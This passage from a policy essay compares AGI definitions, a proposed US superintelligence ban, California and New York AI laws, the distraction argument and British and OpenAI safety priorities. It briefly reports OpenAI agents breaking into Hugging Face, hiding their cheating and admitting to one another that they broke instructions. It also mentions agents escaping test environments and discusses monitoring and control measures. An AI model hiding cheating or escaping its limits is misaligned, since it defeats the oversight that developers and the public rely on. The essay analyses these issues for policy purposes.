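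The first part used to be much broader. In an earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is close to many definitions of AGI, and a prosecutor could have used evidence from 2026 to argue that it already covered Astra. Sanders announced his plan on 3 September, the day Brockman told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the earlier wording, that remark would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had a system the ban covered. By changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" and "a broad range" to "most", the sponsors moved the threshold for the permanent ban from roughly AGI to a level above it.

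### The bill applied to Astra and to an image generator

Whether Astra exceeds people "across most domains" depends on which people and which domains. The bill's sponsors compare a system with "human" performance, which could mean that of a typical adult, an expert or the best person alive. Astra falls well short of the systems described in the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, which outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

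The research definitions offer two ways to apply the test. If the bill used the ten domains of the AGI Score, "most" would mean at least six. GPT-5 had full marks in only two (reading and writing, and mathematics), and nobody has published scores for Astra. Even full marks would show only that a system matches a well-educated adult, because the scale stops there. Google DeepMind's ten faculties would work better, since a system's score on each is the share of people it beats. The department could then say that a system exceeds people in a faculty if it beats more than half of a representative sample. But the department would have to choose that threshold, and a different one, such as 99 per cent, would produce a very different ban.

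The test for destroying or disempowering humanity avoids these questions. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, praised the sponsors for defining superintelligence partly by its ability to overcome the federal government. ControlAI argued that this definition targets the development that threatens extinction without requiring legislators to predict how such a system would work. That argument is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can define intelligence.

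But evaluators can't run that test. Astra does take over a simulated company network, and evaluators have to judge how close that is to taking over a state. The answer also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many copies are running, what they can access and how well the government defends itself. One copy of Astra is surely no threat to the federal government, but it is harder to be sure about a million copies of its successor. The sponsors' summary doesn't specify how many copies make up one "system".

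The ban on warning signs covers much more of what AI can already do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber also lists the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, which an adviser who worked on the bill said was included to prevent recursive self-improvement.

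Present agents have shown at least one of these traits. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors themselves warn in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Supporters could accept this and reply that the traits are dangerous whether or not AI already has them. But then the bill would ban some present AI systems as well as superintelligence, which voters wouldn't know from its title.

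The pause is the only part of the bill with a numerical trigger. The Standard reports that it covers systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ integer or floating-point operations, and that the new department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. European law presumes systemic risk at the same figure. The table applies each part of the bill to Astra and to the invented 12-billion-parameter image generator used to test the European rules.

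| Part of the bill | GPT-6 Astra | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds people in most domains | Unclear, because the comparison is unspecified | No |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Not shown, and no direct test is possible | No |
| Shows warning signs | Probably, for deception and AI research | Only if making convincing fakes counts as "deceiving humans" |
| Pause at $10^{25}$ operations | Very probably covered | About 70 times too small |

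The bill would leave the generator almost unaffected, which is not a flaw in a bill about extinction. But the reach of its entry for warning signs depends on the meaning of "deceive". A voice cloner is made to produce speech that listeners take for someone else's. The permanent ban would cover the cloner, a program that runs on a smartphone, if the ability to deceive means that a system's output can fool people, but not if it means that the system misleads people on its own initiative.

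During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies couldn't deploy systems they hadn't yet released. Astra is already on the market, so customers could keep using it. But if OpenAI found that Astra gave dangerous laboratory advice, the company apparently couldn't retrain it to refuse, unless the final text made an exception for safety repairs. The pause also has no end date because it depends on staffing a new cabinet department, so Congress could prolong it, even unintentionally, by underfunding the department.

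### Prison and vague words

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the scale of harm they fear, but it is much easier to tell whether an engineer is building a nuclear weapon than whether one is breaking these provisions.

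American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids. Caleb Max, who heads a trade association that favours business-friendly AI laws, called the bill's penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional, according to TRT Haber. He also thinks some executives could say they have already crossed the bill's threshold, which would in practice make the bill a ban on AI. He represents the industry, but the first row of the table supports his complaint about definitions.

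One could defend the vagueness as a deterrent. If a company can't tell where superintelligence begins, and its engineers could go to prison for reaching it, the company will stay well below it. The sponsors may want this, given how little warning they expect. But prosecutors would decide which companies to pursue, and a government with friends in the industry might not base that decision on how dangerous the companies' models are.

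Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agrees that Congress needs to act quickly but thinks the bill neglects other tools, such as independent organisations that would check companies' safety practices. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill that also mentions artificial superintelligence, is closer to that approach. Congress Docket describes its testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The programme would help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence. Because S. 2938 treats superintelligence as a subject for study, a loose definition would do little harm.

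Sanders had tried a different trigger six months earlier, in a draft bill published in March to halt the construction of new AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Its findings cite both the 2023 pause letter and the later call to prohibit superintelligence, but enforcing it would only require identifying a data centre. The measure is crude because it would stop construction whether the computers were meant for cancer research or for a superintelligence.

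### Laws that don't need either word

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers fakes made with AI or any other software, so changing the legal definition of "artificial intelligence" would not exempt them. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. A prosecutor has to prove what the image shows and who published it, regardless of the size of the model used to make it.

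The American law also has gaps. It covers a fake only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a genuine picture, and like the European ban, it doesn't cover images of people in bikinis. Unlike the European ban, it covers a boy who posts a fake nude of a classmate, but not if he makes the picture and keeps it to himself. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly produce or distribute such forgeries. It passed the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which also lists bills to protect people's voices and likenesses and to raise penalties for impersonation by AI in robocalls. All of these bills would apply to a small voice-cloning tool, which the superintelligence bill was never meant to cover.

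California and New York regulate the largest models, also without defining AGI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report most serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

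California's computation threshold is ten times the one in the superintelligence bill. The hypothetical general assistant from the European comparison, at $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, would be subject to the bill's pause but would fall short of California's threshold by a factor of almost three. The bill has the lower threshold even though its pause would stop work altogether, while California mostly requires the developers it covers to publish plans and report incidents.

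California's closest equivalent to "destroy or disempower humanity" is its definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company can dispute how likely such an incident is, but a court could measure the harm against these thresholds.

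A standard based on countable events can still exclude the incidents that would give the earliest warning. Under California's reporting rules, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it wouldn't qualify on that ground.

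## How the choice of definition changes attention and safety priorities

A definition of AGI can affect safety work even if no law uses it, because it influences which dangers people expect and how soon. Critics argue that warnings about AGI or extinction take attention and money away from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes. This is known as the distraction argument. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The distraction argument makes a causal claim that can be tested, but there is much better evidence about public opinion than about governments and companies.

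### The argument, taken apart

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from press articles. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet.

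According to the argument, if the warnings have all these effects, they distract from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues consider whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm.

Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they were in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played down risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

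The last example is out of date, because California has since regulated catastrophic risk through SB 53. Congress has also passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. American legislators have therefore acted on both kinds of harm, though nobody knows whether they would have done more about deepfakes without the extinction warnings.

That uncertainty also limits the reply to the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues point out that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news, and that AI ethics organisations kept receiving money. But interest in almost every AI topic grew after ChatGPT, so attention to present harm could have risen less than it would have without the focus on extinction. They are right that the critics have little evidence of distraction, but they also concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudiced text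 from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

### What headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how it was written. Participants then rated various outcomes, including how capable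 AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how large their impact would be. (Not every experiment included all three ratings.)

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower ratings of immediate harms. In the third experiment, which compared all the ratings, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

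One result from the second experiment points the other way. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could also easily be chance. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

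The experiments can't show the effects of years of news coverage, because participants saw only five headlines. A person can also rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The study's title is therefore slightly overstated. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

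In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on AI, three for each of six themes (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

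According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the results show that it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method measures only relative appeal, so one theme had to come last even if every message was persuasive. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a representative. Even so, if existential warnings are the least compelling messages about AI, they are unlikely to be drawing public attention away from all other concerns about it.

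Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications groups and want policies that would reduce the risk of extinction as well as smaller harms. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create public demand for these policies. This almost reverses the distraction argument, because present harms would attract the attention while some of the resulting rules would address future harms. Campaigners for abused children might reasonably worry about what would happen to their cause once those rules had passed.

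They also found that people in five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They argue that officials and lobbyists mostly decide what happens when the public cares little about an issue. Extinction warnings could therefore shift priorities inside a ministry or a company without changing public opinion. Neither study tested whether different definitions of AGI change people's concerns.

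### Britain's institute changes its remit

In 2023, the British government described a broad job for its AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The fuller plan, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for testing: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society (including discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

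The AI Safety Summit that autumn had a narrower agenda. The UK government chose to focus mainly on misuse and loss of control, and said existing international and national processes were better suited to bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs. One of the four roundtables on risk covered democracy, human rights and fairness, but present harms received less attention than the dangers of the most advanced AI. Whether the people affected were worse off as a result depends on how well those other processes dealt with their problems.

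It is much less clear why the institute dropped bias from its scope in February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new criminal misuse team, whose subjects would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. One would expect the institute to have moved away from such ordinary crime if fear of AGI had displaced concern about present harm. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that the change matched what the public expected of the institute. He kept risks from "the models themselves" within its scope, but neither his letter nor the press release mentions AGI.

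Fortune noted that Kyle's language resembled recent calls to be less risk-averse about AI. A wish to appear tough on crime and friendly to business would explain the new name at least as well as a fear of AGI. The published documents contain no evidence of that fear, though it can't be ruled out, because ministers don't always give their real reasons.

Budgets are better evidence of priorities than names. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the British Budget of October 2026 allocated more than £415 million to AI security:

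- £165 million for protection against biological threats
- £120 million for the institute
- £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems
- £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield"

The institute's share is nearly twice its annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* gives as about £66 million. By contrast, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) mentions £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs, the subject Americans found most compelling in the message test.

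This difference doesn't establish displacement either. The government pays for much of its work on fraud, child abuse and unemployment from other budgets, and most of the security money is for biological threats and cyberattacks, which matter whether or not AGI is near. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the plans to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These events seem more likely to have prompted the spending than any forecast of AGI.

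### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI has changed its list of priorities too. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), the company said it was becoming more careful "as our systems get closer to AGI". That version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

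Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would still address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. But it no longer tracks persuasion as one of the areas where a worrying result can delay a release, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities.

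OpenAI's changes to what it tracks only partly fit the distraction argument. It stopped tracking persuasion, a harm that present chatbots can do, and kept tracking self-improvement, which is central to fears about AGI. But it also moved several other AGI-related dangers to a lower tier of "research categories", which it studies but doesn't track because they don't yet meet its criteria. These include a model working alone for long periods, copying itself without permission and undermining safeguards. A company that simply ranked AGI above everything else would probably have kept those on the main list. The change is well documented, but its cause has to be inferred. OpenAI may have found persuasion too hard to measure, or wanted fewer obstacles to releasing products.

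European law has since restored part of what OpenAI removed. The EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI can't leave that risk entirely to its usage rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, summarises how the company meets the Code and California's law.

### Planning by AGI level or by dangerous ability

Researchers at Google DeepMind have described risk in terms of how close a system is to AGI. Morris and colleagues accompany their grid with examples of risk at each level of autonomy, from people trusting an AI consultant too much to misalignment in a fully autonomous agent. Shah and colleagues also use a level on the grid to illustrate the systems they want to prepare for.

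OpenAI uses capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a specific dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic took a similar approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Evaluators test, for example, whether a model can attack well-protected computers without help. If it can, the developer must add safeguards, regardless of the model's other abilities.

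The two methods can disagree about the same system. An AI model that was very good at breaking into networks but failed at most office work would rank low for generality on the grid, yet it would cross a cyber threshold. An assistant as good as the median professional at most tasks would count as "Competent AGI" but might not cross any threshold. A small voice-cloning model would not draw attention under either method.

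Astra's release shows the practical advantage of thresholds. OpenAI's president left users to decide whether the model was AGI, but the company had already designated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards whatever users decided.

However, thresholds cover only the dangers that someone has listed, and the company that writes the list can shorten it. Thresholds also become outdated. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed limits that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Broad levels of ability are more useful for anticipating dangers not yet listed and for deciding what to research years ahead.

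The same developer can use both methods, with levels to plan its research and thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Google DeepMind's release policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, also relies on thresholds, called "critical capability levels".

### Forecasts of different things

Definitions also affect how urgent the problem seems, because forecasts of "AGI" may be about very different systems. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

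| Forecast in 2026 | What counts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Passing four set tests, including a conversation test and an old Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Harder tests, including a long conversation with images and sound, and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
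| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The two Metaculus questions give the fairest comparison, since each attracted between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on the same site. The gap of about four years between their forecasts probably comes mostly from the different tests they use. The 18-year gap between the second question and the expert panel is harder to explain, because both the definition and the forecasters differ. The requirement for physical skill can't be the reason, since only the second Metaculus question, which has the earlier date, includes it. Outperforming most professionals in every occupation may be much harder than passing a few tests, or the panel may be more sceptical than Metaculus forecasters.

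The panel's date also assumes that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and its median member gave this an 80 per cent chance. If half of that 80 per cent falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40 per cent, so the date by which the panel thinks AGI more likely than not is later than 2050.

All four forecasts predate Astra's release, so they may have changed since. But a new model wouldn't remove the difference between the definitions. A minister who reads "AGI by 2028" might expect a machine that can do almost any office job before the next election, although that date comes from a question about a far less capable system.

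### How a definition can reverse a budget

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The numbers are invented, and the units could be lives or money.

Programme A tackles a present harm that causes a loss of 100 every year. It prevents 5 per cent of that loss for ten years, so its benefit is $0.05 \times 100 \times 10 = 50$. Programme B reduces a possible catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100,000. It prevents 1 per cent of that loss if the catastrophe happens, which has probability $p$ over the same ten years. Its expected benefit is

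$$0.01 \times 100{,}000 \times p = 1{,}000p$$

B is better than A if $p$ is above 5 per cent, and worse if it is below. An official who raises her estimate of $p$ from 3 to 9 per cent should therefore switch from A to B.

A definition of AGI can lead her to do this by mistake. Suppose she estimates $p$ by multiplying the chance of AGI within ten years by the chance that AGI would cause the catastrophe. Under a loose definition, AGI might have a 60 per cent chance of arriving but only a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe if it arrived, so $p$ is 3 per cent. Under a strict definition, AGI might have a 20 per cent chance of arriving, but it would be more powerful and have a 15 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, so $p$ is again 3 per cent and Programme A is better.

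The definition shouldn't affect the result, because calling a system something else doesn't make it more or less dangerous. The result is wrong only if the chance of arrival comes from one definition and the danger from the other. Multiplying 60 per cent by 15 per cent gives 9 per cent, which makes Programme B appear nearly twice as good as A. Multiplying 20 per cent by 5 per cent gives 1 per cent, a third of the correct figure. An official could easily make either mistake if she took the date for "AGI" from one report and the consequences from another.

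She could also underestimate $p$ by counting only catastrophes that AGI might cause. If a state laboratory could use a narrow genome model to start a pandemic, excluding that model because it isn't AGI would lower the estimate without making anyone safer.

The result depends just as much on how well Programme B works. If B prevented 0.1 per cent of the loss instead of 1 per cent, $p$ would have to exceed 50 per cent before B was better. Nobody has measured the effect of safety work on a catastrophe that has never happened, so B's effectiveness may be even less certain than the date of AGI. There may also be other choices. Suppose Programme C costs the same and is 60 per cent as effective as A against the present harm and as B against the catastrophe.

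| Chance of catastrophe, $p$ | A: present harm only | B: catastrophe only | C: some of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 10 | 36 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 10% | 50 | 100 | 90 |

C is the best choice when $p$ is between about 3.3 and 7.5 per cent, and it is not the worst at any of the three values in the table. This makes it attractive to a government whose advisers can't agree on $p$. It would be less attractive if serving both aims made it much worse at each.

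### Measures that serve both aims

Incident reporting is a good candidate for Programme C. A regulator could require developers to report serious failures of their safeguards, such as users making thousands of fake nude images or an agent leaving its test environment. Developers could use the same form for both, recording what the system could access, which safeguard failed and who was affected. Officials would learn about present abuse and see whether agents were becoming harder to contain.

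Britain is building part of such a system. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. As described, the unit would not handle a wave of deepfakes. Giving it both jobs could save companies from reporting to two offices, but staff who trace rogue agents may not be the right people to help victims of sexual abuse.

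Outside testing can also serve both aims, because much of the difficulty is getting access to a model and finding people who can test it. The AI Security Institute already studies both criminal misuse and loss of control. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute is evaluating the latest models after working with their developers and the American government. One visit to a developer could check whether a filter stops sexual images of real people and whether an agent stays within the limits on its access. According to its official page, the institute exists to study the risks of "advanced AI", so it can test a model without first deciding whether the model is AGI.

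Developers can also monitor their own models for both kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges its safeguards by stage: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company under pressure from rivals may be tempted to cut monitoring to save money, which is a reason for outsiders to check that it is running.

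These measures do little to stop a fraudster who runs voice-cloning software on his own phone. Protecting pensioners from such calls is mostly a job for banks, telephone companies and the police, and it needs its own budget whatever the government believes about AGI.
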